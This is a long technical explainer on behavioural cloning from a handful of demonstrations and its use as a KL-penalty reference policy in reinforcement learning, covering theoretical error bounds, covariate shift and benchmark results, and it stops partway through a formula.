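# Behavioural cloning from a handful of demonstrations as a reference policy in reinforcement learning

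## What is a reference policy cloned from demonstrations?

Behavioural cloning trains a model to imitate an expert. Someone records the expert doing a task, and the model learns by supervised learning to predict what the expert did next in each recorded situation. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which can steer a car or move a robot arm on its own, but tends to do so poorly when trained on only a handful of recordings. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, point out that expert recordings are costly and often scarce, and that cloning alone is typically not enough in complex environments. Engineers therefore often continue with reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and they keep the cloned policy as a reference policy, a fixed standard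 for measuring the learner.

### The setting

Suppose a robot arm has to put a red block into a bowl. A person steers it through the task five times by remote control, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands.

The *state* is the information on which the arm acts at a given moment, here the images and joint positions. The *action* is the command it carries out next. Real arms accept a continuous range of commands, but suppose that when the gripper hangs over the block only three are possible: lower, move left, raise. A *policy*, written π, gives each action a probability in each state. One attempt at the task, from the starting position until someone resets the arm, is an *episode*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, H. After every step the arm receives a *reward*, a number that might be 1 when the block lands in the bowl and 0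 at all other times. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

Textbooks often add a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* does (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026). One can leave out the discount factor when the horizon is fixed.

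Each of the five recorded runs is a *demonstration*, a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. It contains no rewards, so good actions are not distinguished from wasted ones. The person at the controls is the *demonstrator*, usually called an "expert" if they perform well. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), a theoretical paper, assumes a demonstrator who is close to optimal, but *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) allows one who acts partly at random and makes mistakes.

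### Cloning as maximum likelihood

The probability that a policy produces a particular recorded run is a product. It contains the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms that belong to the environment do not depend on the policy, so they drop out of the comparison between policies. What remains is the cloning objective for N demonstrations:

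$$\pi^{\mathrm{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi_h(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)$$

Behavioural cloning picks the policy, among those the model can represent, that makes the recorded actions most probable. It needs only pairs of states and actions, without a reward or a model of how the arm moves.

When states are few enough to list, the policy can be cloned by counting how often the person took each action in each state. Suppose all five runs pass through the state with the gripper over the block, and the person lowered it in four of them and first moved left in one. The cloned policy then lowers with probability 4/5, moves left with probability 1/5 and never raises. Wagenmaker and colleagues give every action the same probability in states that no run visited. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* adds one to every count first, which changes the probabilities of lowering, moving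 left and raising to 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. This keeps every action possible, which the penalty below requires.

Camera images never repeat exactly, so in practice a neural network predicts the action and generalizes from one image to similar ones. Many such networks are trained on squared error and output a single action, which is enough to control a robot arm. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that a reference policy needs to output a distribution over actions, because comparing two policies requires one. Commonly, the network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve.

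### From ALVINN to cloning followed by reinforcement learning

Histories of the method usually start with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, credits the method to Dean Pomerleau's work on ALVINN and later work by Bain and Sammut. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau reported training the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than on a person's driving. The correct answer for each picture was a curve, calculated from the road's geometry, that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train the network on a person's driving later, but he already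 saw that a network shown only accurate driving would get no examples of how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake.

Two years later, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described a working system. The network's input is the current camera image, its target is the direction in which the person is steering, and about five minutes of driving at four miles per hour are enough to train it. To add the mistakes missing from the person's driving, software shifted and rotated each image in 14 ways, so that the van seemed to be off course, and corrected the steering direction to match. ALVINN later drove at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. However, after training on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, it swerved from side to side when driving the same road in the other direction, because it had learned to steer largely by the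 ditch.

Cloning has since become a first stage in many systems. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) calls it the earliest approach to imitation learning and says that newer methods usually use it as a starting point for another method. A well-known example is demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), which *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) introduced for robotic hands. Its hammering task needed a second stage because the cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. DAPG therefore trains the cloned policy further with reinforcement learning, and adds a term to the training that pulls the policy towards the demonstrated actions, more weakly as training goes on.

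DAPG's extra term goes back to the demonstrations themselves. The methods that use a reference policy compare the learner with the cloned policy instead, which has the advantage of giving an answer in every state, including those that no demonstration reached. (Whether the answer is any good there is another matter.)

### KL divergence and the penalised objective

The comparison nearly always uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over actions it is

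$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{a} p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The KL divergence from p to q is the average, over actions drawn from p, of the logarithm of each action's probability under p divided by its probability under q. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if p can pick an action to which q gives probability zero, which is why adding one to every count matters.

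In the earlier example of the gripper over the block, the reference policy gives probability 5/8 to lowering, 2/8 to moving left and 1/8 to raising. A learner that always lowers has a divergence of log(8/5), about 0.47, from this policy. The divergence is log 4, about 1.39, for a learner that always moves left, and log 8, about 2.08, for one that always raises. The rarer an action was in the demonstrations, the further a learner that always takes it diverges from the reference policy.

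Swapping p and q changes the value of the KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the reference policy comes first, the learner that always moves left has an infinite divergence, because the reference policy sometimes lowers and this learner never does. Rudner and colleagues and *Demonstration-Regularized RL* put the learner first. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), who train simulated cars in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, put the cloned policy first.

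For a whole episode one adds up the divergence at every step, averaged over the states that the learner itself reaches:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_h(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref},h}(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\right]$$

The penalised objective is then the total reward minus a multiple of this sum:

$$J_{\lambda}(\pi) = V^{\pi} - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

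λ is the *penalty weight*, the reward the learner loses per unit of divergence. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the learner copies the reference policy everywhere except over the block, where it always moves left. It reaches that state once per episode, so its penalty is 0.1 × 1.39, or about 0.14. Under this objective, it beats the reference policy only if the change raises its chance of getting the block into the bowl by more than 14 percentage points.

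Since the divergence is an average of log-ratios, one can also charge the penalty action by action, replacing each reward with

$$r_h(s,a) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_h(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},h}(a \mid s)}$$

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* points to this form as the link with the training of language models.

### The jobs a cloned policy can do

A cloned policy can serve as a penalty target, but it can also serve other purposes, and "using demonstrations" may refer to quite different setups in different papers.

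The simplest use of a cloned policy is as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which then updates the policy's parameters, as in DAPG. Unless someone keeps a frozen copy, the original is lost after the first update. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) describes a variant for robot manipulation in which the cloned policy keeps proposing actions and reinforcement learning trains a second component that adds a correction to each.

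Starting from the cloned policy also guides exploration. Policy gradient methods such as DAPG discover new behaviour by sampling from the policy's own action probabilities. An untrained arm moves about randomly and may never get the block into the bowl, in which case every reward is 0 and it has nothing to learn from. An arm that starts with the cloned policy at least reaches for the block. However, it will hardly ever try actions to which the cloned policy gives almost no probability, which limits what it can discover.

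A cloned policy can be the target of a penalty without being the starting point for training. Cornelisse and colleagues fit one to human driving data, freeze it, and train a separate network from scratch in a simulation where that new network controls every car. The human data influence the new network only through the KL penalty.

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) presents BRIDGE, an algorithm that builds a set of policies centred on the cloned one and searches only inside it. A policy belongs to the set if its distribution over whole runs is close enough to the cloned policy's in Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two probability distributions. A penalty would only discourage the learner from moving far from the cloned policy, whereas BRIDGE excludes every policy outside the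 set. The set's radius shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations about halve it.

The cloned policy's remaining use is to generate behaviour for people to judge when nobody can write the reward down. In *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, it generates pairs of runs, a person picks the better run of each pair, and the algorithm estimates a reward from these choices. The learner then tries to maximise the estimated reward, with a penalty for departing from the cloned policy.

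Macuglia and colleagues describe ChatGPT as first learning to imitate selected examples of good responses and then being trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In chatbot training, the imitation stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and *Demonstration-Regularized RL* likens it to behavioural cloning.

### How many is a handful?

Robotics researchers measure demonstration sets by the number of runs. The original DAPG experiments used 25 demonstrations per task, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022), which built on them. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) calls 20 remote-controlled runs per task "few-shot", and *Reflex* (2026) used 50 per task to fine-tune a robot model. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the runs in the two recent papers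 adjust the existing skills of large models already trained on other data, while the DAPG demonstrations had to teach a skill from scratch.

Driving research measures demonstrations by duration. Cornelisse and colleagues compare cloned policies trained on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recordings. The recordings come in nine-second scenes, so 30 minutes is about 200 scenes, or about 18,000 state-action pairs at ten steps per second. ALVINN's five minutes of driving produced far fewer examples. The network took in a new image about 50 times, which gave 50 original images and 750 training examples including the shifted copies. At ten steps per second, five minutes would have given 3,000 originals.

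For a chatbot, a demonstration is a written response. If each word or piece of a word counts as an action, one response of moderate length supplies hundreds of state-action pairs.

The letter N is also ambiguous. In *Demonstration-Regularized RL* it is the number of whole runs, while in Rudner and colleagues' paper it is the number of single pairs. If the block task takes 100 steps, the same five recordings are N = 5 in the first notation and N = 500 in the second. Converting N to the same unit isn't enough to compare two datasets, because neighbouring moments of one run look alike. Pomerleau worried that a long straight stretch near the end of training would make the network forget how to take curves, so he kept a varied store of 200 examples. A policy usually learns less from 500 pairs taken from five runs than from 500 pairs taken from 500 runs, and the error bounds in *Demonstration-Regularized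 RL* accordingly depend on the number of independent runs.

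## How much can a few demonstrations teach in theory?

A learner that cannot generalize learns only the right actions in the states a demonstration passed through. Suppose that before each run of the block task someone puts the block on one of ten marked spots, chosen at random. The chance that a new episode starts from a spot that none of N demonstrations covered is 0.9^N, which is 59% for five demonstrations and 12% for twenty. A policy cloned by counting can only guess what to do from such a spot.

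States need not be equally likely. Those of intermediate probability cause the most trouble, because common states almost surely appear in the demonstrations and the robot seldom meets very rare ones. A state with probability p adds p(1 − p)^N to the chance of meeting a state that is missing from all N demonstrations. This contribution is largest when p = 1/(N + 1), or one in eleven for ten demonstrations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) adds up these contributions over S states and finds that the chance that the demonstrator's next run is in an unseen state at a given step is on average at most 4S/(9N).

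### From unseen states to a quadratic bound

A wrong guess can lose more than one step's reward. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound because a cloned policy's actions determine which states it reaches next. After one mistake, it may be in a state the demonstrator never visited.

Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Assume the worst, that the first mistake forfeits all reward from then on. The first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs the remaining H − t + 1 steps, so the expected loss is

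$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} (H-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \;\le\; \min\{H,\; H^2\varepsilon\}$$

One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that mistake spoils. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the loss is 4.9 for 100 steps and 18.8 for 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples it.

Many mistakes are less final than this. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a demonstrator who could take over after any mistake and get back on course with a total loss of at most u. The learner's loss is then at most uHε, with ε measured in the states the learner reaches. u is small for a car slightly off the centre of its lane, but may be most of the episode for a car in a ditch.

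Substituting S/N for ε gives an expected loss of order H²S/N, which is the bound Rajaraman and colleagues prove for a deterministic demonstrator. For a demonstrator who acts partly at random, they prove a bound of order H²S log N / N. They argue that counting how often the demonstrator took each action gives the right probabilities on average, so the cloned policy loses nothing in expectation until it enters an unseen state. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the number of actions. Comparing the two policies' action probabilities state by state would give a looser bound, because the error in estimating A probabilities shrinks only at the rate √(A/N).

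Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that, for every learning algorithm, there is some task on which the expected loss is at least of order min(H, H²S/N). Ross and Bagnell had already given an example in which the loss grows quadratically with the horizon H, but it concerned a policy with a given error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning from a single demonstration loses nothing on that example.

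The upper bound is useless for a handful of demonstrations. With 100 steps, 50 states and ten demonstrations, H²S/N is 50,000, although the loss cannot exceed 100. Including the factor of 4/9 reduces this to about 22,000. Ignoring constants, the bound falls below 100 only with more than 5,000 demonstrations.

For the worst tasks, the lower bound rules out loose algebra as the explanation. The hard task in the proof resembles a sorting line. At each of 100 steps, a part of one of ten kinds arrives at random and an operator presses one of four buttons. A wrong button stops the line until the end of the episode. The buttons also change meaning at every step, on a schedule the learner doesn't know. With ten demonstrations, there is a 35% chance that none of them showed the arriving kind of part at that step. A blind guess is wrong three times out of four, so the line has a 26% chance of stopping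 at each step, and the cloned policy sorts about three of the 100 parts on average.

Letting the learner practise on the line and ask the operator for the right button does not help in this worst case, because a wrong press stops the line and leaves no further button choices to ask about.

### One rule for all steps

Now suppose the buttons keep the same meaning at every step. One demonstration then gives 100 examples of a single rule, instead of one example of each of 100 rules. A longer horizon now helps, because each extra step gives another example of the same rule. With 100 steps, the chance that the demonstration misses a given kind of part is 0.9^100, about one in 38,000, so a policy cloned from it will almost certainly sort everything.

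Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, turn this into a general result. Let Π be the set of policies that the model can represent, which they take to be finite and to contain the demonstrator's policy π^E. Let R be the largest total reward an episode can bring. They analyse cloning with the log loss, which is the maximum likelihood objective under another name. For a deterministic demonstrator, with probability at least 1 − δ,

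$$V^{\pi^{\mathrm{E}}} - V^{\pi^{\mathrm{BC}}} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The bound does not depend on the horizon H. The proof uses the probability that the learner and the demonstrator disagree at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whichever policy is acting, because the two behave identically until they first disagree. The demonstrator's episodes are therefore enough to estimate it, whereas Ross and Bagnell's argument has an extra factor of H from moving from the demonstrator's states to the learner's. The learner earns what the demonstrator would have earned in an episode without a disagreement, and loses at most R in an episode with one.

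The logarithm comes from the number of candidates. A deterministic policy that departs from the demonstrator in 30% of all runs has a 2.8% chance of matching ten demonstrations, however long they are. That risk is acceptable with two candidates, but among a million such policies, about 28,000 would match all ten.

The horizon-free bound and the quadratic one are compatible. Foster and colleagues show how the loss depends on whether the policy uses the same parameters at every step and on how the rewards are scaled:

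| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R log\|Π\| / N | HR log\|Π_h\| / N |
| Reward of up to 1 per step (R = H) | H log\|Π\| / N | H² log\|Π_h\| / N |

Here Π_h is the set of rules available at a single step. With 50 states and four actions, log|Π| is 50 × log 4, or about 69, if the same rule applies at every step. It is 100 times as large if each of 100 steps has its own rule. Having separate rules therefore adds one factor of H, and rewards of up to 1 per step add the other, which gives the quadratic bound again. In the block task the only reward is 1 for success, so R is 1 and the loss is the drop in the success rate.

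Nearly all practical systems use the same network at every step, so the left-hand column applies to them. Its bound still guarantees little with ten demonstrations. In the example with 50 states and four actions, at 95% confidence, the bound falls below R only after about 580 demonstrations, and even with two candidate policies it takes 36.

The result also assumes that Π contains the demonstrator's policy. If the best available policy still picks the wrong action at a rate ε₀, the bound for ordinary cloning that counts wrong actions has an extra term of order RHε₀, which more demonstrations cannot remove. Log loss can avoid the horizon factor, but only under a stricter measure of the mismatch. In the experiments where Foster and colleagues found that a simulated walker did not lose more on longer episodes, the demonstrator was a neural network and the clone had the same architecture, which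 is impossible to arrange with a human demonstrator.

### Demonstrators who vary or make mistakes

A demonstrator who acts partly at random is harder to learn from. Foster and colleagues show that the loss can then be of order R√(log|Π|/N), so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic demonstrator. If rewards come at every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows with H², even with only two candidate policies that each use the same parameters at every step.

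The lower bound of Foster and colleagues seems to contradict the H²S log N / N bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, which improves roughly as 1/N even when the demonstrator's actions vary. But Rajaraman and colleagues bound the average over many datasets, while the lower bound is about a single dataset, which is all an engineer with five recordings has. If a person lowers the gripper 80% of the time and lowering is the better action, five recordings may by luck show it 100% of the time, making the clone better than the person, or 60% of the time, making it worse. These deviations largely cancel when averaged over many datasets.

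Recording errors can further increase the number of demonstrations needed. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, a 2026 paper on noisy expert feedback, studies a learner that sees corrupted versions of the expert's actions but has to match the uncorrupted expert. It constructs a task in which the number of runs has to grow in proportion to the horizon, even if the learner has only two candidate policies and can question the expert during practice. At a corruption level of 0.2 and a permitted loss of 0.03, the paper's formula gives a minimum of 68 runs of 100 steps, or 679 runs of 1,000 steps.

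All these results depend on checking whether two policies chose the same action. A real robot arm takes continuous commands, so two policies almost never choose exactly the same one. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) describes a separate line of work for this case. That work assumes the physical system is stable enough to keep small differences in commands from growing, and bounds how far the robot drifts.

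### What practice can add

So far the learner has had little besides the recordings. If it also knows how the environment responds to each action, it can do better in states the demonstrations missed by choosing actions that lead back to where the demonstrator went. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that copies the demonstrator in every recorded state and chooses such actions in the others, which lowers the bound for a deterministic demonstrator from H²S/N to H^(3/2)S/N. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that the exponent of 3/2 cannot be improved in general. In the running example the bound drops from 50,000 to 5,000, which is still 50 times the largest possible loss.

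A few demonstrations can teach much more on tasks where mistakes are obvious because a wrong action leads to a dead end, as when a walking robot falls over. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyses a method that tries to match how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action there. On these tasks, its loss is of order min(1, √(S/N)), whatever the horizon. With 50 states (S) and ten demonstrations (N), that is about 1 out of 100, whereas the bounds for cloning allowed a loss of all 100.

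Suppose a part arrives on the sorting line that no demonstration showed at that step. The recordings still show the line running at all later steps, and only one button keeps it running, so a learner that knows what each button does can work out which one the operator would have pressed. Cloning doesn't use this information because it treats each step separately.

The trick fails if actions do not affect later states. Xu and colleagues construct tasks in which the robot stays in one state for the whole episode whatever it does, and the same method's loss again grows in proportion to the episode length H.

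*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) examines how far practice can replace demonstrations when the learner has to discover how the environment works. Its lower bound includes a minimum number of demonstrations, which rises with the variability of the demonstrator's results, and an amount of practice that depends on how many models of the environment the learner has to consider. When there are many such models, practice can make up for a shortage of demonstrations, but the learner still needs that minimum number.

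### How close is the clone to the demonstrator?

The bounds above concern lost reward. A reference policy also needs the right action probabilities, and a policy can earn full reward without them.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) takes this to an extreme. Every question has two possible answers and both are correct, so a learner scores perfectly without any demonstrations. But suppose the demonstrator always gives the same answer to a given question, there are 2m equally likely questions, and the learner is trained on m examples. At least half of the questions are missing from those examples, so the learner has no information about which answer the demonstrator picks for them. If it gives any probability to the answer that the demonstrator never picks, the KL divergence from learner to demonstrator is infinite. No sample size m avoids this, since the number of questions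 can always be twice as large.

With the demonstrator first in the KL divergence, the add-one rule of *Demonstration-Regularized RL* keeps the value finite. If N_h(s) demonstrations were in state s at step h, and N_h(s,a) of them took action a there, the rule gives

$$\pi^{\mathrm{BC}}_h(a \mid s) = \frac{N_h(s,a)+1}{N_h(s)+A}$$

Maximum likelihood gives the same formula if one adds a penalty of log(1/π_h(a|s)) for every action in every state, which is large when the probability is very small.

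If a demonstrator visits a state with four actions three times and takes the first action each time, plain counting gives the probabilities (1, 0, 0, 0), and the add-one rule gives (4/7, 1/7, 1/7, 1/7). The more cautious second estimate is reasonable because three observations are weak evidence. Someone who takes the first action only half the time would still take it three times in a row with probability 1/8.

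Suppose the person takes the second action 5% of the time. There is an 86% chance that it doesn't appear in three demonstrations, in which case the divergence from the person's policy to the plain-counting policy is infinite. The divergence to the add-one policy in the example is 0.43.

Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, reviews what is known about the rule, which goes back to Laplace. With A possible actions and n observations, the expected divergence from the true probabilities to the add-one estimate is at most

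$$\log\left(1+\frac{A-1}{n+1}\right)$$

whatever the true probabilities are. For four actions and three observations this is log(7/4), or 0.56. A demonstrator who always takes the same action reaches this maximum exactly, so the add-one rule is at its worst with the most consistent demonstrators. After 100 observations the figure is down to 0.03.

These small divergences add up over an episode. A clone that has seen each state three times and samples its actions from the add-one probabilities will repeat 100 actions of a consistent demonstrator with probability (4/7)^100, or about 5 in 10²⁵. A cloned policy that is run on its own should therefore take the most probable action.

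The add-one rule also works better when there are few possible actions. If a chatbot chooses among 50,000 word pieces and the same one followed three times out of three, the rule gives it a probability of 4/50,003, less than one in ten thousand. Mourtada notes that other smoothing methods have replaced the rule in language processing, and analyses estimators that adapt to how many of the options occur. If only s of the A options ever occur, no estimator can guarantee an error much below s log(A/s)/n, but for small s this is far smaller than A/n.

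For whole episodes, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves that if there are at least as many demonstrations as actions, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi^{\mathrm{E}} \,\|\, \pi^{\mathrm{BC}}) \;\le\; \frac{6SAH\,\log(2e^4N)\,\log(12HN^2/\delta) + 18AH}{N}$$

Ignoring logarithms, this is of order SAH/N, because there are SA probabilities to estimate at each of H steps and each estimate improves in proportion to the number of demonstrations, N. The number of actions appears here but not in the bound on lost reward, because the divergence depends on the probability the clone gives to every action. The dependence on the horizon is only linear because the average is over states that the demonstrator reaches, so the clone's mistakes cannot compound.

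The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on this rate in general, up to logarithmic factors. But the guarantee is far too weak to be useful with a handful of demonstrations. With 50 states, four actions, 100 steps and ten demonstrations, it ensures only that the divergence is below about 1.2 million, at 95% confidence. The add-one rule never gives an action a probability below 1/14 in this example, so the actual divergence cannot exceed 100 × log 14, or 264. A policy that ignores the demonstrations and picks all four actions with equal probability has a divergence of at most 139 from the demonstrator. The guarantee falls below 139 only with more than half a million demonstrations.

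Generalization could reduce these numbers. The corollary with SAH/N is a special case of a theorem that covers any set of policies, provided that each policy gives every action some minimum probability and the set includes a slightly randomized version of the demonstrator's policy. In the general theorem, SA is replaced by d, which is roughly the number of parameters per step. If 20 known features of a state and action determine the demonstrator's preferences, d is 20, and the main term is a tenth of what it was with the 200 separate probabilities in the example. The term also no longer depends on the number of states, which is practically unlimited for camera images. This result assumes that the features capture the demonstrator's behaviour, and 20 may not be enough for a person operating a robot arm.

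## What goes wrong in practice when demonstrations are few?

A typical failure of a cloned policy starts with a small error. Suppose that in all five recordings of the block task the gripper comes down within 5 millimetres of the block's centre, but the cloned policy steers it 7 millimetres off. None of the recordings contains an image from that position, so training did not determine what the network should do there, and its output depends on how it happens to extrapolate. It might steer back, or it might drift another 3 millimetres the same way, where its next output is even less reliable. If the drift continues, the gripper eventually closes on air. The person never missed the block, so in every recording the arm moved to the bowl after the gripper closed. The policy therefore moves the empty gripper to the bowl and opens it there.

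The arm's own actions have taken it to states unlike those in the demonstrations, a problem called *covariate shift*. In *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when such failures begin. They compared an ordinary cloned policy with DARP, a policy that looks up similar recorded states while it acts, in six simulated episodes where the cloned policy failed and DARP succeeded. Both policies earned the same reward at first, and in all six episodes the state at the step where their rewards diverged was rarer than 99% of the states in the training data.

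They also let the cloned policy run towards failure and, every ten steps, started DARP from a copy of the current state. DARP could still score highly when started as late as about halfway through a cube-stacking episode, or about 80% of the way through an episode with a one-legged hopping robot. The cloned policy had not learned how to recover from its early mistakes, even though recovery was possible.

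### Why held-out demonstrations are a poor test

Researchers usually check a supervised model by measuring its error on held-out data. For a cloned policy, those data are more runs by the demonstrator, who never holds the gripper 10 millimetres off centre. Two policies can predict these runs equally well and still behave differently in states the runs don't cover.

Park and Levine (2026) produced such policies on purpose in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. Their demonstrator is a program that moves a simulated arm in a human-like way and can supply unlimited demonstrations. They trained policies on inputs that differed only in scale, for example with the position coordinates multiplied by 10. The prediction errors were almost indistinguishable, but the success rates differed substantially. They then had the program compute what it would have done in the states each policy reached. The policies'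 error relative to those actions tracked success better.

Held-out error can also be a poor guide to when to stop training. In two experiments with 10,000 and 30,000 demonstrations, Park and Levine found much higher success at the end of training than at the point where the held-out loss was lowest. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, report the opposite on a system they built to be difficult, where the held-out loss kept falling while the policy's behaviour got worse. The only reliable test is therefore to run the policy. Held-out error is an even weaker check with five demonstrations, because holding one back removes a fifth of the training data and covers only one starting position.

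### Results with one to ten demonstrations

*Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)* (Ford, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) cloned policies from a single episode of about 1,000 steps. They scored an average of 708 on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and 704 on Hopper, the one-legged robot. By comparison, DARP scored about 5,500 and 3,500 on versions of these tasks, though from different demonstrations.

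Real robots can succeed with a few demonstrations if the task hardly varies. In *Training-free Behavior Cloning*, Adang, Chen and colleagues (2026) flew a drone through two gates with BPC, a policy that blends stored recordings instead of training a large network. They also tested BPC and DARP on a simulated hand.

| Demonstrations | Task | Method | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Drone flies a loop | BPC | 10 of 10 flights |
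| 4 | Drone flies a figure of eight | BPC | 8 of 10 flights |
| 10 | Hand opens a door | BPC / DARP | 93% / 97% |
| 10 | Hand hammers a nail | BPC / DARP | 73% / 59% |
| 10 | Hand turns a pen | BPC / DARP | 24% / 29% |

With ten demonstrations, success rates range from about 25% to nearly 100%, so the number of demonstrations alone is a poor predictor of success. The drone stayed within about 10 centimetres of a recorded flight on average, but it only had to repeat a path, which is easier than handling a block that may lie anywhere.

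The task changes along with the number of demonstrations, so the table is not a learning curve. Pfeifer and colleagues' results are closer to one. Their cloned policy stacked cubes in 47% of trials, but in only 34% when trained on a much smaller dataset. Its success rate fell from 37% to 12% at threading a needle-like tool through a ring, and from 46% to 28% at putting a block on a peg.

### The dispute over thinned trajectories

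In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) got a far better result from cloning one demonstration. Their cloned policy nearly matched the expert on simulated walking and running tasks.

Earlier comparisons often made cloning look hopeless with so little data, partly because researchers commonly thin the demonstrations before training. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes keeping every twentieth state-action pair, starting from a random one, which leaves about 50 pairs per demonstration. A cloned policy then has to infer the 19 actions in between, while a method that trains in the simulator can fill the gaps from its own experience. Thinning is a reasonable way to make a benchmark harder, but someone who has recorded a whole run has no reason to discard 95% of it. Scores on thinned data therefore understate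 what cloning can learn from one recording.

*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) introduced ValueDICE, which matches the expert's state and action frequencies, and reported that it outperformed cloning even when both learned from one whole trajectory. Li and colleagues reproduced this advantage and traced it largely to regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its few examples too closely and was included in ValueDICE's code. When they added weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, to cloning, it did about as well as ValueDICE. ValueDICE itself failed on thinned trajectories.

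However, the benchmarks also make cloning look better than it is. Li and colleagues point out that the simulated robots always respond to an action in the same way and start from nearly the same position. *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (2021) adds that test episodes therefore hardly differ from the demonstrations, so a method that generalizes badly can still score well. One complete demonstration of the block task would cover only one of its ten starting spots.

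Ford and colleagues also used a complete episode, but their cloned policies did poorly. One likely reason is that they trained by maximum likelihood, which requires the policy to output a distribution over actions. Li and colleagues' policy outputs a single action, and they noticed that performance suffered badly when the same network also had to learn how widely to spread its actions. A reference policy needs a distribution too, so the near-expert results may not carry over to it.

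### Continuous commands and chunks of actions

With continuous commands, a cloned policy is nearly always slightly off, and Simchowitz and colleagues ask how much a slight error can grow.

In a simplified version of their argument, x is the arm's deviation from the demonstrated path and u is the policy's correction:

$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.05\,x_t + u_t$$

The sign is fixed but unknown, and it cannot be learned from the demonstrations because the demonstrator never deviates. If the policy corrects in proportion to the deviation, u = kx, the deviation is multiplied at each step by k + 1.05 or k − 1.05, depending on the sign. For any k, at least one of these factors has a magnitude of 1.05 or more, so a deviation of 1 millimetre can grow to 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

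In this version, deviations grow if the policy does nothing. The actual theorem is more surprising, because it concerns systems in which deviations die out by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of such systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Any smooth policy that matches the demonstrator in the recorded states makes deviations grow in one of the two. If ε_N is the prediction error achievable from N demonstrations, the error when the policy acts is at least

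$$C\,\min\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_N,\; c\}$$

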